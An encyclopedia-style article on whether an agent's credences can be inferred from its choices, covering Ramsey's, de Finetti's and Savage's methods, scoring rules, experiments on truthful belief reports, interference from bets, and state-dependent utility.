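# Whether an agent's credences can be inferred from its choices alone

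## What a credence is, and three ways it might depend on choice

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually represented by philosophers as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who thinks rain fairly likely tomorrow might have a credence of 0.7 in rain. Credences matter in Bayesian statistics, decision theory and the theory of knowledge, where many writers define or measure them by what an agent would choose, especially the bets it would accept. An agent is anything that acts on what it believes and wants, though most of the literature is about people. Whether choices alone settle an agent's credences, or allow anyone else to work them out, is still in dispute.

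"Credence" is a technical word for a familiar state. Sturgeon, in *The Tale of Bella and Creda*, points out that everyday talk sorts people coarsely, into theists, atheists and agnostics, and also finely, by how sure they are of something. One person may be sure that a candidate will win an election, for example, and another three-quarters sure. Credences are the states in the fine sorting.

On the usual view, the number assigned to a credence describes how confident a person is and is not part of what they are confident about. In *Betting against the Zen Monk*, Elliott (2019) is confident that he will never be a karaoke world champion, and that attitude is about his singing, not about a probability. Some philosophers hold instead that having a credence is believing something about a probability. We also don't have to assume that people's credences are exact numbers, since a range would work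 as well for most purposes.

### One person and one bet

Suppose Ines has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow, and so a credence of 0.3 that it will stay dry. A friend offers her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. How much the ticket is worth to her depends on how likely she thinks rain is and how much she wants the dollar. A utility is a number for how strongly an agent wants an outcome. We can assign winning nothing a utility of 0 and winning $1 a utility of 1. If we assume that every cent adds the same utility for sums this small, 60 cents in cash has a utility of 0.6.

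To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the credence that this outcome will come about, then add up the results. For the ticket:

credence in rain × utility of $1 + credence in no rain × utility of $0 = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, Ines should take whichever option has the highest expected utility. If her friend offers her either the ticket or 60 cents in cash, she takes the ticket. If the cash is 80 cents, she takes the cash. At 70 cents, she doesn't mind which she gets.

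These are facts about what Ines would do if her friend made the offers, and they hold even if he never does, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Such facts are called choice dispositions. In one common sense of "prefers", saying that Ines prefers the ticket to 60 cents reports a choice disposition. Elliott describes a second sense, in which a preference is a mental attitude of wanting the facts to be one way rather than another. He thinks an observer can infer this attitude from a person's choices in most cases, but not all.

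Only the first sense is suitable for asking whether *choices alone* reveal credences. An attitude of favouring one thing over another is as hidden as a credence, so an observer who starts from such attitudes has already skipped part of the problem.

### Why philosophers turned to choice

The example also works in reverse. Ines's friend doesn't know her credence in rain and can't observe it directly, but he can find out the price at which she would switch from the ticket to the cash. If she switches at 70 cents, chooses by expected utility, and values each additional cent equally, as assumed above, then her credence in rain is 0.7.

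Augustus De Morgan wrote in 1847 that by degree of probability we really mean degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* cites this remark alongside the later work of Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Ramsey wrote that the degree of a belief is a causal property of it, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it".

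Ramsey made this rough idea more precise by proposing a law of psychology. If something good or bad depends on a proposition that a person is unsure of, the person counts it at a fraction of its full value, and the fraction is the same for every good or bad thing that depends on that proposition. This fraction is the person's degree of belief in the proposition. So Ines counts the dollar at 0.7 of its value, and tomorrow's wet shoes and ruined picnic at 0.7 of their badness. The single number is useful because it helps to explain many choices that otherwise have little in common. Ramsey then sketched a method for recovering such numbers from a person's preferences.

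In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript from 1929, Ramsey no longer treated a subjective probability as a fact about a person's psychology. He now took it to express a requirement of consistency on the theory that people choose whatever has the highest expected utility. But his earlier, psychological reading set the terms for the debate about what credences are.

Ines's friend can't see her credence, but perhaps Ines can tell what it is without watching herself bet. Dogramaci (2016) develops the view that people have a special kind of introspective access to their own degrees of belief. He calls this view unpopular but closer to common sense than its rivals. If he is right, observing their choices is only one way for people to learn their own credences. Other people still have to infer Ines's credence from what she does, including what she says.

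### The constitutive, determination and evidential claims

Elliott complains that critics of the choice-based approach have mostly attacked a caricature of it. One reason is that "credences depend on choices" can mean several things.

It can mean that having a credence is nothing more than having certain dispositions to choose. This is the constitutive claim. If it is true, Ines's confidence consists of her readiness to swap the ticket for anything over 70 cents, together with other dispositions like it, and no further state lies behind them. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti wrote in a way that suggests this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his definition, a person's credence in an event is *p* exactly when the person would buy or sell, for *p* units of utility, a bet worth 1 unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If that definition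 is a full account of what a credence is, the constitutive claim follows.

The determination claim is that two agents with the same choice dispositions must have the same credences. Someone could accept this without having a view on what credences are.

The evidential claim is that an observer who knew only an agent's choice dispositions could work out its credences.

Circles illustrate how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Two circles with the same circumference must have the same area, so the counterpart of the determination claim is true. But an area isn't a length, and having a certain area is more than having a certain circumference, so the counterpart of the constitutive claim is false. Whether the counterpart of the evidential claim is true depends on what the person measuring the circle knows. She can work out the area from the circumference *C* if she knows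 that the area equals *C*²/4π, but not from the measurement alone.

The determination claim follows from the constitutive claim. If Ines's credence just is a certain bundle of dispositions, then anyone else with that bundle has that credence. But the determination claim doesn't entail the constitutive claim, as the circles show, so refuting the constitutive claim doesn't refute the other two. Suppose a critic proves that a credence is something more than a readiness to choose, such as a brain state that causes the readiness. Each such state could still produce a pattern of choices that no other state produces, so that the same pattern always goes with the same credence.

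Elliott reads Ramsey as holding roughly this position. For Ramsey, a belief comes before the preferences it helps to cause and is distinct from them, but under suitable conditions those preferences show how strong the belief is. Elliott finds similar caution in the statistician Peter Walley, who in 1991 described beliefs as behavioural dispositions but a page later required only that beliefs entail such dispositions, adding that "there may be more to them than that". Elliott doubts that many people ever held the constitutive claim in its bare form, although he allows that some do.

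If the determination claim is true, there is a rule that leads from dispositions to credences, but the evidential claim also requires an observer to know that rule. Ines's friend relied on such a rule when he assumed that she maximises expected utility and values every cent alike. In practice, then, nobody infers credences from choices alone. Observers also use a theory of how agents choose, and a mistake in that theory leads to a mistake about the credence.

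Conversely, if an observer could work out the credences of every possible agent without error, the determination claim would have to be true. Two agents with the same dispositions but different credences would give the observer the same information, so her conclusion would be wrong about at least one of them. But psychologists and economists usually want less than this. A method that is right, or nearly right, about the agents they are likely to meet would be enough, and such a method could exist even if the determination claim failed for some strange agent. Elliott, for example, expects strong correlations between people's preferences and credences, with no guarantee in the individual case.

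To refute the determination claim, a critic has to describe two possible agents who share every choice disposition but differ in some credence. One such pair is enough, and it also refutes the constitutive claim and the version of the evidential claim that allows no errors. The more modest evidential claim fails only if such pairs are common or if observers have no way to learn the rule.

### Which choices count

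All of this leaves open which choices the two agents have to share, or the observer has to know about.

The smallest set contains only the choices that an agent actually makes. Suppose that Paul has a credence of 0.9 in rain, and that he and Ines each choose once between the ticket and 60 cents. Both take the ticket, even though their credences differ, and an observer who saw only those choices could conclude only that each credence is at least 0.6. If "choices" means choices actually made, there are far too few of them for the determination claim to hold, since most people make few bets and nobody bets on everything they have an opinion about.

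A larger set adds every choice that the agent would make, with its present desires, if someone offered it other options. This is what "choice disposition" ordinarily means. Ines and Paul now differ, because at 80 cents she would take the cash and he would keep the ticket. This set also matters for a thesis Elliott calls Entailment, according to which an agent's actual preferences at a time always settle its credences at that time. If preferences are dispositions, an agent's actual preferences already cover offers that nobody has made, but not how the agent would choose if it wanted different things. Elliott is inclined to reject Entailment, and he distinguishes it from a more cautious thesis, Limited Entailment, on which preferences settle credences only in some cases.

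Someone might look beyond an agent's present desires because what a belief leads a person to do depends on what the person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses the example of a person who believes that it will rain. She will take an umbrella only if she also believes that it will keep the water off and doesn't want to get wet. Similarly, if Ines had no interest in the dollar, the ticket would have an expected utility of 0 for her whether her credence in rain was 0.7 or 0.1. Her friend could instead watch whether she takes an umbrella. But if she didn't mind getting wet either, he might have to ask how she would choose if she did mind, or if she did want the dollar.

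The largest set also includes the choices the agent would make with other desires, provided that whatever state carries the credence stays the same while the desires change. If wanting a dry day made Ines more confident of getting one, her choices under that desire would reveal the wrong credence.

Each claim gets weaker, and so easier to defend, as the set grows. If the determination claim covers only actual choices, one short record shared by Ines and Paul refutes it. If it covers choices under every possible desire, a critic has to find two agents who would choose alike whatever they wanted, yet differ in how confident they are. The constitutive claim also gets weaker, since anyone who thinks that credences are nothing over and above the smaller set of facts must grant that they are nothing over and above a larger set that includes it. So does the evidential claim, because a larger set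 gives the observer more to go on. But the information also gets harder to obtain. Ines's friend can watch her actual choices and test a fair number of her dispositions by making offers, but he can't make her want different things while keeping her opinion of the weather fixed.

### Four views of what a credence is

Behaviourism is the view that states of mind are just patterns of actual and possible behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, the issue is whether being disposed to act as though something is true is the same as believing it or only an outward sign of believing it. Behaviourists hold that it is the same, and a behaviourist who counts only choices as the relevant behaviour accepts the constitutive claim.

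Functionalism is the view that a mental state's typical causes and effects make it the state it is. On this view, a high credence in rain might be the inner state that dark clouds typically cause and that, combined with a wish to stay dry, typically leads people to pick up umbrellas. Choices are among the effects, but a functionalist can count others as well, and functionalists differ on how much weight choices deserve (Elliott gives them a special place).

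According to interpretivism, an agent's credences are whichever ones best make sense of the agent. The philosopher Patrick Maher, whom Elliott quotes, held that we are correct to attribute credences and utilities to a person when they belong to the interpretation that makes the best sense of the person's preferences. Whether choices alone determine an agent's credences then depends on what else the interpreter may consider. David Lewis, for example, also considered the evidence a person has encountered in life.

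Primitivism is the view that credence is a basic notion, which can't be defined in terms of choices, causes, interpretations or anything else. A primitivist can still treat Ines's bets as good evidence of how confident she is. But the link between her bets and her confidence would not be true by definition, so psychologists would have to establish it by studying people.

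## How to measure a credence from bets, preferences and scored reports

Philosophers, statisticians and economists have devised five main procedures for calculating a credence from choices. Each should give 0.7 for Ines, but they rely on different assumptions about her. It helps to compare Ines, who values every cent equally, with her sister Clara, who is also 0.7 confident of rain but gets less utility from each extra cent than from the one before. For Clara, winning *x* dollars has a utility of √*x*, so a dollar has a utility of 1 and 25 cents has a utility of 0.5.

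### De Finetti's betting rate

De Finetti's method uses the price at which a person would either buy or sell a bet. Ines's price for the rain ticket is 70 cents, since she would also want at least that much to sell such a ticket and pay out the dollar. *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson 2014) calls a bet fair for an agent who would take either side of it. The agent's betting rate is the price of a fair bet divided by its prize, provided that ratio is the same for every fair bet on the proposition. Ines's fair price for a rain ticket that pays $10 should therefore be $7.

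De Finetti argued that people should keep their betting rates in line with the rules of probability to avoid a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose Ines would pay 70 cents for the rain ticket and 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker who sells her both collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. To avoid this loss, her prices for the two tickets should add up to $1. The argument is about how people ought to bet, and real people may bet differently.

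Clara's price gives the wrong credence even though she makes no mistake. The ticket has an expected utility of 0.7 × √1 + 0.3 × √0 = 0.7 for her, the same as 49 cents in cash, so she would sell it for anything above that. Someone who took her price in dollars as her credence would put it at 0.49, when it is 0.7.

Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, concludes that when de Finetti spoke of defining probability through bets, he was describing a way to measure opinions that people already have. As evidence, Berkovitz cites de Finetti's awareness that people might not value each unit of money equally and might not care much about their bets. If a credence were a betting rate by definition, these problems could not make the rate misrepresent it. De Finetti also wrote that a person's decisions are observable and the opinions behind them are not. Berkovitz grants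 that some passages suggest a definition, but if he is right, de Finetti did not hold the constitutive claim.

Someone also has to be able to settle the bet. Nobody can settle a bet on whether it rained on a certain hillside a million years ago. Any method that pays people according to what happens has the same limit. In his later work, de Finetti assigned probabilities only to events that could in some sense be verified.

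### Ramsey's utility scale

Ramsey thought betting was a sound but inexact way to measure credences, partly because money has diminishing value and partly because some people like or dislike gambling for its own sake. He proposed measuring how much a person wants various things before measuring how confident the person is of anything. Choices under uncertainty depend on both credences and utilities, so to avoid circularity he started with a proposition that the person believes to degree 1/2 and cares about only because of the bet.

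Suppose there is a banknote in a drawer, and Clara doesn't care in the least whether its serial number is odd or even. Her friend offers her a choice of two deals:

- $1 if the number is even, nothing if it is odd
- nothing if the number is even, $1 if it is odd

Clara would rather have a dollar than nothing, but she is indifferent between the deals. If *h* is her credence that the number is even, the deals have these expected utilities:

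*h* × U($1) + (1 − *h*) × U($0)

*h* × U($0) + (1 − *h*) × U($1)

Because U($1) is greater than U($0), these are equal only when *h* = 1/2. So her friend has found a proposition that she believes to degree 1/2 without first knowing any of her credences, or how much more she wants $1 than $0.

He can now build a utility scale. He sets U($0) at 0 and U($1) at 1, then asks Clara what sum of cash she finds exactly as good as a deal that pays $1 if the number is even and nothing if it is odd. She says 25 cents, so 25 cents has a utility of 1/2. Next he asks what sum is as good as a deal that pays $1 if the number is even and 25 cents if it is odd. She says about 56 cents, so that sum has a utility of 3/4. Each further question of this kind finds the sum whose utility is halfway between two he already knows.

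Only now does he bring in the rain. Clara prefers the rain ticket to 25 cents but prefers 56 cents to the ticket, so the ticket's utility lies between 1/2 and 3/4. By filling in the scale he finds that she is indifferent between the ticket and 49 cents, which has a utility of 0.7. According to expected utility theory, where P is her credence:

U(ticket) = P(rain) × U($1) + P(no rain) × U($0)

If P(no rain) = 1 − P(rain), this rearranges to Ramsey's formula:

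P(rain) = [U(ticket) − U($0)] / [U($1) − U($0)] = (0.7 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.7

Ines would swap the ticket for 70 cents, which also has a utility of 0.7 on her scale. So the formula gives both sisters the same credence, though their prices differ by 21 cents. The result doesn't depend on where the scale starts or how large its units are. If U($0) were 20 and U($1) were 30, the ticket would have a utility of 27, and (27 − 20)/(30 − 20) is still 0.7.

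Elliott thinks the formula helps explain why we can put credences on a scale from 0 to 1. The ticket can't be better than a guaranteed dollar or worse than nothing, so its place between the two is always a fraction from 0 to 1. But he doesn't offer the formula as a definition of credence, and he doubts that people always follow expected utility theory, even for bets this simple. He defends the formula by pointing out that most rival theories of choice keep it, or something close to it, as a special case.

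The method also fails if the dollar is worth more to Clara on a wet day than on a dry one, because the formula uses the same U($1) in both cases. Ramsey tried to prevent this by treating the prizes as complete descriptions of how things turn out, such as having the dollar on a wet day. This makes the theory less vulnerable to the problem, but her friend must then ask Clara stranger questions, which require her to compare whole possible worlds.

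### Savage's comparisons of events

The American statistician Leonard Savage, in his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, began with comparisons of likelihood. If Clara would rather get a dollar if it rains than a dollar if a coin lands heads, Savage infers that she thinks rain is more likely than heads. This inference requires only that she want the dollar, whatever the shape of her utility for money.

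To put a number on Clara's credence in rain, her friend could fill a bag with ten numbered balls and draw one. Suppose Clara doesn't mind which ball wins her the dollar. Then she thinks all ten are equally likely, and since exactly one will be drawn, her credence in each is 1/10. She would rather win the dollar if it rains than if one of balls 1 to 6 is drawn, but she would rather bet on balls 1 to 8 than on rain. She is indifferent between rain and balls 1 to 7, so her credence in rain is 0.7. A bag with more balls would give more decimal places.

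Savage proved that a version of this works for every event at once, if a person's preferences meet certain conditions. The preferences are between what he called acts. An act is any way of assigning outcomes to the possible states of the world, and an event is a set of such states. In words, his conditions are:

- The person can rank any two acts, and the rankings never run in a circle.
- If two acts have the same outcomes in some states, the choice between them depends only on the other states. (This is the sure-thing principle.)
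- A better outcome is better in whichever states it comes about, leaving aside events that the person treats as impossible.
- Which of two events the person would rather have a prize depend on doesn't change with the prize.
- The person prefers some outcome to some other.
- If the person prefers one act to another, it is possible to divide the states so finely that changing either act's outcome in any one of the pieces leaves the preference as it was.
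- If an act is at least as good as each outcome that a second act could lead to, then it is at least as good as the second act, and the same holds with "at least as bad". (This matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.)

Savage showed that if a person's preferences meet these conditions, every event can be given a probability and every outcome a utility so that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. A proof of this kind is called a representation theorem. The utilities are fixed apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. The probabilities are unique as long as each outcome is worth the same in every state.

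The theorem is about preferences and leaves open what produces them. If Clara meets the conditions, she chooses *as if* she had a credence of 0.7 and maximised expected utility. To conclude that her confidence really is 0.7, we must also assume that it guides her choices in the way the mathematics describes.

Healy notes in *ExpEcon Methods* (lecture slides updated in March 2026) that Savage's approach requires a person's entire ranking of acts, which would take too many questions to collect. Some of those questions would also be hard to understand, because any outcome can be paired with any state. Clara, for example, would have to consider how much she would like a dry picnic during a downpour.

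### Matching a bet to a lottery

Experimenters can ask far fewer questions if they use a lottery with odds that everyone accepts. They offer a choice between a prize if it rains and a stated chance of the same prize, then vary that chance until the person is indifferent. Ines becomes indifferent at 70%, and so does Clara, because both options offer the same prize and its utility affects each option equally.

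Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, use a list of 100 rows. Each row offers a choice between a bet that pays $8 if the event happens and a lottery that pays $8 with a 1% chance on row 1, a 2% chance on row 2, and so on up to 100%. The participant chooses the row at which to switch from the bet to the lottery, and the computer picks one row at random to count. If Ines's true credence is 0.7 but she switches at row 60, the computer might pick row 65, giving her a 65% chance of the prize when she could have had what she regards as a 70% chance. Switching at row 70 would give her the option she prefers on every row.

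This works if Ines believes the stated odds and doesn't prefer known odds to unknown ones. People who do prefer known odds will switch early, so their answers will understate their credences.

### The quadratic scoring rule

De Finetti later grew dissatisfied with bets because someone who expects a bookmaker to take advantage of her prices has a reason to misstate them. So he turned to a scoring rule, which pays people according to how close their stated probability comes to the truth. Berkovitz reads the change as a search for a better way to measure credences and finds no sign that de Finetti thought he was redefining probability.

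Under the quadratic scoring rule, a person reports a number *q* between 0 and 1. In a version with payments in dollars, she receives 1 − (1 − *q*)² if it rains and 1 − *q*² if it stays dry. If her credence in rain is *p*, her expected payment is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²

The report affects only the final term, which is smallest when *q* = *p*, so anyone who wants the highest expected payment should report their credence. Ines values every cent equally, so she cares only about the expected payment. Economists call this being risk-neutral. With *p* = 0.7, her expected payment is 0.79 − (*q* − 0.7)², so she reports 0.7.

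Clara maximises her expected utility, which is 0.7 × √[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + 0.3 × √(1 − *q*²). The table shows how the sisters would fare with five reports.

| Report *q* | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Ines's expected utility | Clara's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $0.75 | $0.75 | 0.7500 | 0.8660 |
| 0.60 | $0.84 | $0.64 | 0.7800 | 0.8816 |
| 0.65 | $0.88 | $0.58 | 0.7875 | 0.8837 |
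| 0.70 | $0.91 | $0.51 | 0.7900 | 0.8820 |
| 0.80 | $0.96 | $0.36 | 0.7800 | 0.8659 |

Clara does best by reporting about 0.65. This costs her 3 cents if it rains and gains her 7 cents if it doesn't, and an extra cent is worth more to her when she is getting less money. An experimenter who assumed she was risk-neutral would conclude that she was less sure of rain than she is.

In *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), the economists Hossain and Okui removed this distortion by paying people in chances of winning a fixed prize. A report of 0.7 then earns a 91% chance of, say, $8 if it rains and a 51% chance if it doesn't. However Clara values $8, reporting 0.7 gives her the best overall chance of winning it. But she now has to combine her own uncertainty about the weather with the stated odds of the lottery. Healy and Kagel show that using a list to match the bet to a lottery makes honesty the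 best policy under weaker assumptions, because a participant can treat each row as a separate choice. But the list gives a weaker incentive to be accurate: a report that is 10 points off lowers the chance of winning by only about half a percentage point, compared with one point under the binarized rule.

### Whether people answer truthfully

To test whether people respond to scoring rules as the theory predicts, researchers need to know what participants believe before asking them. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance, for example 8 in 10, that a random draw would select the red urn rather than the other urn. They then asked how likely the red urn was to be selected. A student who believed this and wanted the best chance of winning $8 should have repeated the number. Over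 ten rounds, the researchers counted any different answer as a false report.

All the students were told that accurate answers would give them the best chance of winning. Sixty of them also saw on screen how each possible answer would change their chances under the binarized rule, and 41.5% of their reports were false. Another 60 didn't see those figures, and 21.7% of their reports were false. The gap was wider when the announced chance wasn't 50%, at 52.8% against 20.3%. In those rounds, 28.3% of the reports from students who saw the figures lay between the announced chance and 50%, compared with 5.8% of the reports from students who didn't. Another group was shown only what their answers had earned, after each round, and their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

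The scoring formula makes such answers tempting. A student who knows that the chance of red is 80% and reports 70% lowers her overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%, but raises her chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. Some students wrote afterwards that they had stayed at or near 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning whatever happened. Difficulty with arithmetic was part of the cause, since false reports fell to 32.5% in a group with a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning. Students who were averse to risk in other choices were no more likely to give false reports, so Clara's kind of utility is an unlikely explanation.

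Danz and colleagues also ran a version that didn't mention beliefs. They offered 162 participants the pairs of lotteries that the scoring rule generates, and told them the odds that each lottery in a pair would count. Most participants didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. When the chance that the red lottery would count was 20%, 50.6% of them chose a pair that corresponds to a report closer to 50%. An observer who saw only these choices, and assumed that people maximise their chance of winning, would conclude that about half the participants disbelieved the odds they had been told.

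Such errors can change the result of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men and women add up numbers, then estimate the chance that they came first in a group of four. Among participants who didn't see the payment figures, men put their chance 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well. Among those who saw them, the gap was 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

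Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and found the same pull towards the middle. This rules out some errors of analysis, but it doesn't show whether other people would behave in the same way. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) argue in their review of the field, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

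Healy and Kagel got a much more favourable result. They compared the binarized rule, the list of lotteries and a version without payment details. Participants answered some questions alone and others in pairs. Each pair had to agree on an answer in an online chat, which let Healy and Kagel read what they believed and whether they planned to report something else. When 12 of the 20 marbles in a jar were red, 96.6% of individuals under the binarized rule correctly gave the chance of red as 60%, compared with 91.7% using the list and 92.1% without payment details. Only 8 of the 61 pairs under the binarized rule, and 3 of the 61 using the list, ever departed from a belief they had stated in the chat. Participants did badly on hard questions under every method, but the chats suggested that they were confused rather than misreporting strategically.

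The difference in results may be due to the screen. The Pittsburgh students used a slider, with payment figures that changed as they moved it, whereas Healy and Kagel's participants typed a number. Clumsiness with the slider can't fully explain the false reports, because Danz and colleagues' other group used it too and gave far fewer of them. Even allowing for errors of up to 5 points, 40.6% of the reports from students who saw the figures were false in rounds where the announced chance wasn't 50%. The moving figures may have drawn attention to the safer payments near the middle. In a further online experiment, Healy and Kagel found that the screen's design affected the results, though they caution that their experiment was not an exact replication.

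Accurate reports don't prove that the incentives worked, either. Healy and Kagel also tried a scoring rule under which anyone who thinks an event more likely than not does best to report 100%. For the jar with 60% red marbles, 89.8% of individuals reported 60% anyway. They appear to have told the truth even though it lowered their chance of winning. An observer would have inferred their credences correctly by taking the reports at face value, but not by assuming they were chosen to maximise the chance of winning. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a blog summary of work by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, reports that elaborate incentives don't always produce better data than simply asking.

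Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision. An experimenter might ask only which event is most likely, or whether a credence is above 30%, and increase the penalty for a wrong answer. For Ines, this would give a range that includes 0.7, and a range is enough for many purposes.

### When the offer changes the belief or the facts

When people bet on events in ordinary life, making the bet can change whether the event happens. The urn experiments avoid this problem. Suppose Nadia is 90% sure that she will make no bet this week, and a friend offers her a ticket that pays $1 if she makes no bet this week. She will pay nothing for it, because buying it is itself a bet and would make it worthless. But she would sell the same ticket for a cent, because selling it is also a bet and she would never have to pay out. Anyone who took her betting rate as her credence would put it at or near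 0.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson call this interference. Ramsey noticed it in 1926, when he compared offering a bet to measuring an electric force by bringing in a charge that disturbs it. Nadia's case is extreme, but milder ones are common. A person confident of falling asleep tonight may lie awake if money depends on it. Someone who bets on being happy next week may spend the week worrying about the bet.

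Bets on one's own actions are especially unreliable. Suppose Ines would rather stay at home than go for a run, and the difference is worth 20 cents to her. Her friend offers her a 70-cent ticket that pays $1 if she runs. She buys it and runs, because the 30-cent gain is worth more to her than staying at home. If he instead offers a 7-cent ticket that pays 10 cents if she runs, she refuses, because a 3-cent gain isn't worth a run. The ratio of price to prize is 0.7 both times, so she has no single betting rate. Some philosophers accept that people have no credences about the actions they are currently choosing between. But Rabinowicz and Eriksson point out that the argument applies to all of a person's future actions, and people plainly do have opinions about what they will do next year.

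An offer can also change a belief without affecting the facts. If Ines's friend has just seen the forecast and is eager to sell her a rain ticket, she may reasonably become less confident of rain. The philosophers Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb reply that her price still matches the credence she has after the offer, which guides her decision. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that her friend wanted to know what she thought before he made the offer. In another of their cases, a bookmaker insists that she agree to a price before he reveals whether she is buying or selling. His offer may leave her credence at 0.7, but she will refuse a price of 70 cents if she suspects that he knows more than she does. Berkovitz notes that if she has never thought about the question, the offer may prompt her to form an opinion.

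Rabinowicz and Eriksson summarise most of these cases in a single condition. Roughly, an agent will buy a bet on a proposition if the price divided by the prize is no higher than her credence, supposing she has the chance to bet, that the proposition would be true if she did. That credence equals her ordinary credence when she bets on rain with a disinterested friend, but it is 0 for Nadia's ticket, however sure she was beforehand.

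The condition assumes causal decision theory, on which people should weigh what their actions cause and ignore what the actions merely indicate. Suppose a woman is confident that she is not a gambler, and someone offers her a bet on whether she is right. Accepting wouldn't make her a gambler, but it would be some evidence that she is one. Under evidential decision theory, she should consider this evidence when deciding whether to bet, so a price that reveals her credence under one theory may not reveal it under the other.

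Experimenters can reduce some of the interference. If a computer generates every offer at random, or the participant sees the whole list of lotteries at once, the offers contain no hint about the answer. A scoring rule needs no bookmaker, but it still gives people a stake in the outcome. Under the quadratic rule, the two possible payments for a reported credence of *q* differ by 2*q* − 1 dollars, so someone who reports a 0.9 credence that she will fall asleep receives 80 cents more if she does. Smaller payments would give her less incentive to fall asleep, but also less reason to report carefully.

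Another response is to accept that betting measures credences reliably only for some propositions. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey compared it to a thermometer, which works only at some temperatures. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that nobody can identify those propositions in advance, because the offer of a bet could in principle carry information about anything.

One might also say that Nadia is disposed to pay 90 cents but loses the disposition as soon as someone makes an offer. Philosophers call such dispositions finkish. For example, a wire connected to a circuit-breaker can be disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, even though the breaker would open at the first touch. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this explanation attractive for rare cases, but they would doubt that betting dispositions existed if offers usually interfered with them. In that case, an observer could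 also hardly use the dispositions to measure anything.

In a more elaborate proposal, which Rabinowicz and Eriksson attribute to Sebastian Enqvist, we imagine a copy of Nadia in another possible world who bets on what happens in ours. The copy's bets can't affect whether Nadia makes a bet, so the copy would pay 90 cents. But the copy might still learn something about our world from being offered a bet. Rabinowicz and Eriksson also object that we know how to set up the imaginary bet only because we already have some idea of Nadia's credence apart from any bets.

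Her friend could instead look at choices that aren't bets on the proposition. If Nadia is 90% sure that she won't bet this week, she may lend out the cash that she would otherwise keep for gambling. So interference refutes the claim that a credence is a betting rate, but not the determination claim, which covers all of her choice dispositions. Her friend just can't work out the credence by dividing a price by a prize.

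## When different credences fit the same choices

Every way of measuring credences from choices assumes something about how people value outcomes, or how they combine those values with their credences. If we change the assumption, different credences often explain the same choices equally well. For each alternative, we have to ask whether it describes a second possible person with different credences or just represents the same person's credences with different numbers. The first would count against the claim that choices determine credences.

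### Money that is worth more in the rain

Tom thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely tomorrow, and a dollar is worth the same to him in either. Bea's credence in rain is only 1/3, but she cycles to work and needs bus fare when it rains, so a dollar has a utility of 2 for her if it rains and 1 if it stays dry. Economists call this state-dependent utility, because the utility of a dollar varies with the state of the world.

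Take any ticket that pays *a* dollars if it rains and *b* dollars if it stays dry. If every cent counts equally within each kind of weather, its expected utilities are:

Tom: 1/2 × *a* + 1/2 × *b* = (*a* + *b*)/2

Bea: 1/3 × 2*a* + 2/3 × *b* = 2(*a* + *b*)/3

Bea's figure is always 4/3 of Tom's, so they rank all such tickets in the same order. Both would sell a $1 rain ticket for any price above 50 cents, but inferring a credence of 1/2 from that price would be correct only for Tom. Finding the chance of winning $1 in a lottery that each values as much as the ticket also gives 1/2 for both, because Bea's lottery winnings are also worth more to her if it rains.

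Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane set out this problem in 1990. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) adapts one of their examples, about exchange rates. Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if a certain bill passes and two dollars if it fails. A woman doesn't mind whether she wins a dollar if the bill passes or a dollar if it fails, so her credence that it will pass appears to be 1/2. But she also doesn't mind whether she wins two euros if it passes or one euro if it fails, so her credence appears to be 1/3. The credence an observer infers depends on which currency the observer assumes has a constant value.

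Tom's choices also fit a credence of 0.01 in rain, if money is worth 99 times as much to him when it rains as when it doesn't. They fit any credence above 0 and below 1, as long as his utilities are adjusted to match.

Bea satisfies Savage's conditions on preference. She prefers more money to less whatever the weather, and changing the size of a prize never changes which event she would rather bet on. Someone who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain and the reverse in the sun violates the conditions. So they rule out some kinds of state-dependent utility but not Bea's, and Savage's theorem yields a unique probability only if we also assume that each outcome is worth the same in every state. As Baccelli points out, that assumption isn't a claim about anyone's choices. He makes the same complaint about Ramsey's method, which assumes that the person's prizes keep their value whether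 or not the starting proposition is true.

Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, worked out conditions for preferences that vary with the event, and found that more than one set of probabilities fits the same preferences. They then gave a reason from economic theory for singling out one set.

Tom and Bea's friend could tell them apart by asking Bea how she gets to work. He could also offer them a different kind of choice. Suppose each of them has a dollar and can press a button that makes rain more likely. Having the dollar gives Bea, but not Tom, a reason to press the button, because her dollar will buy more of what she needs if it rains.

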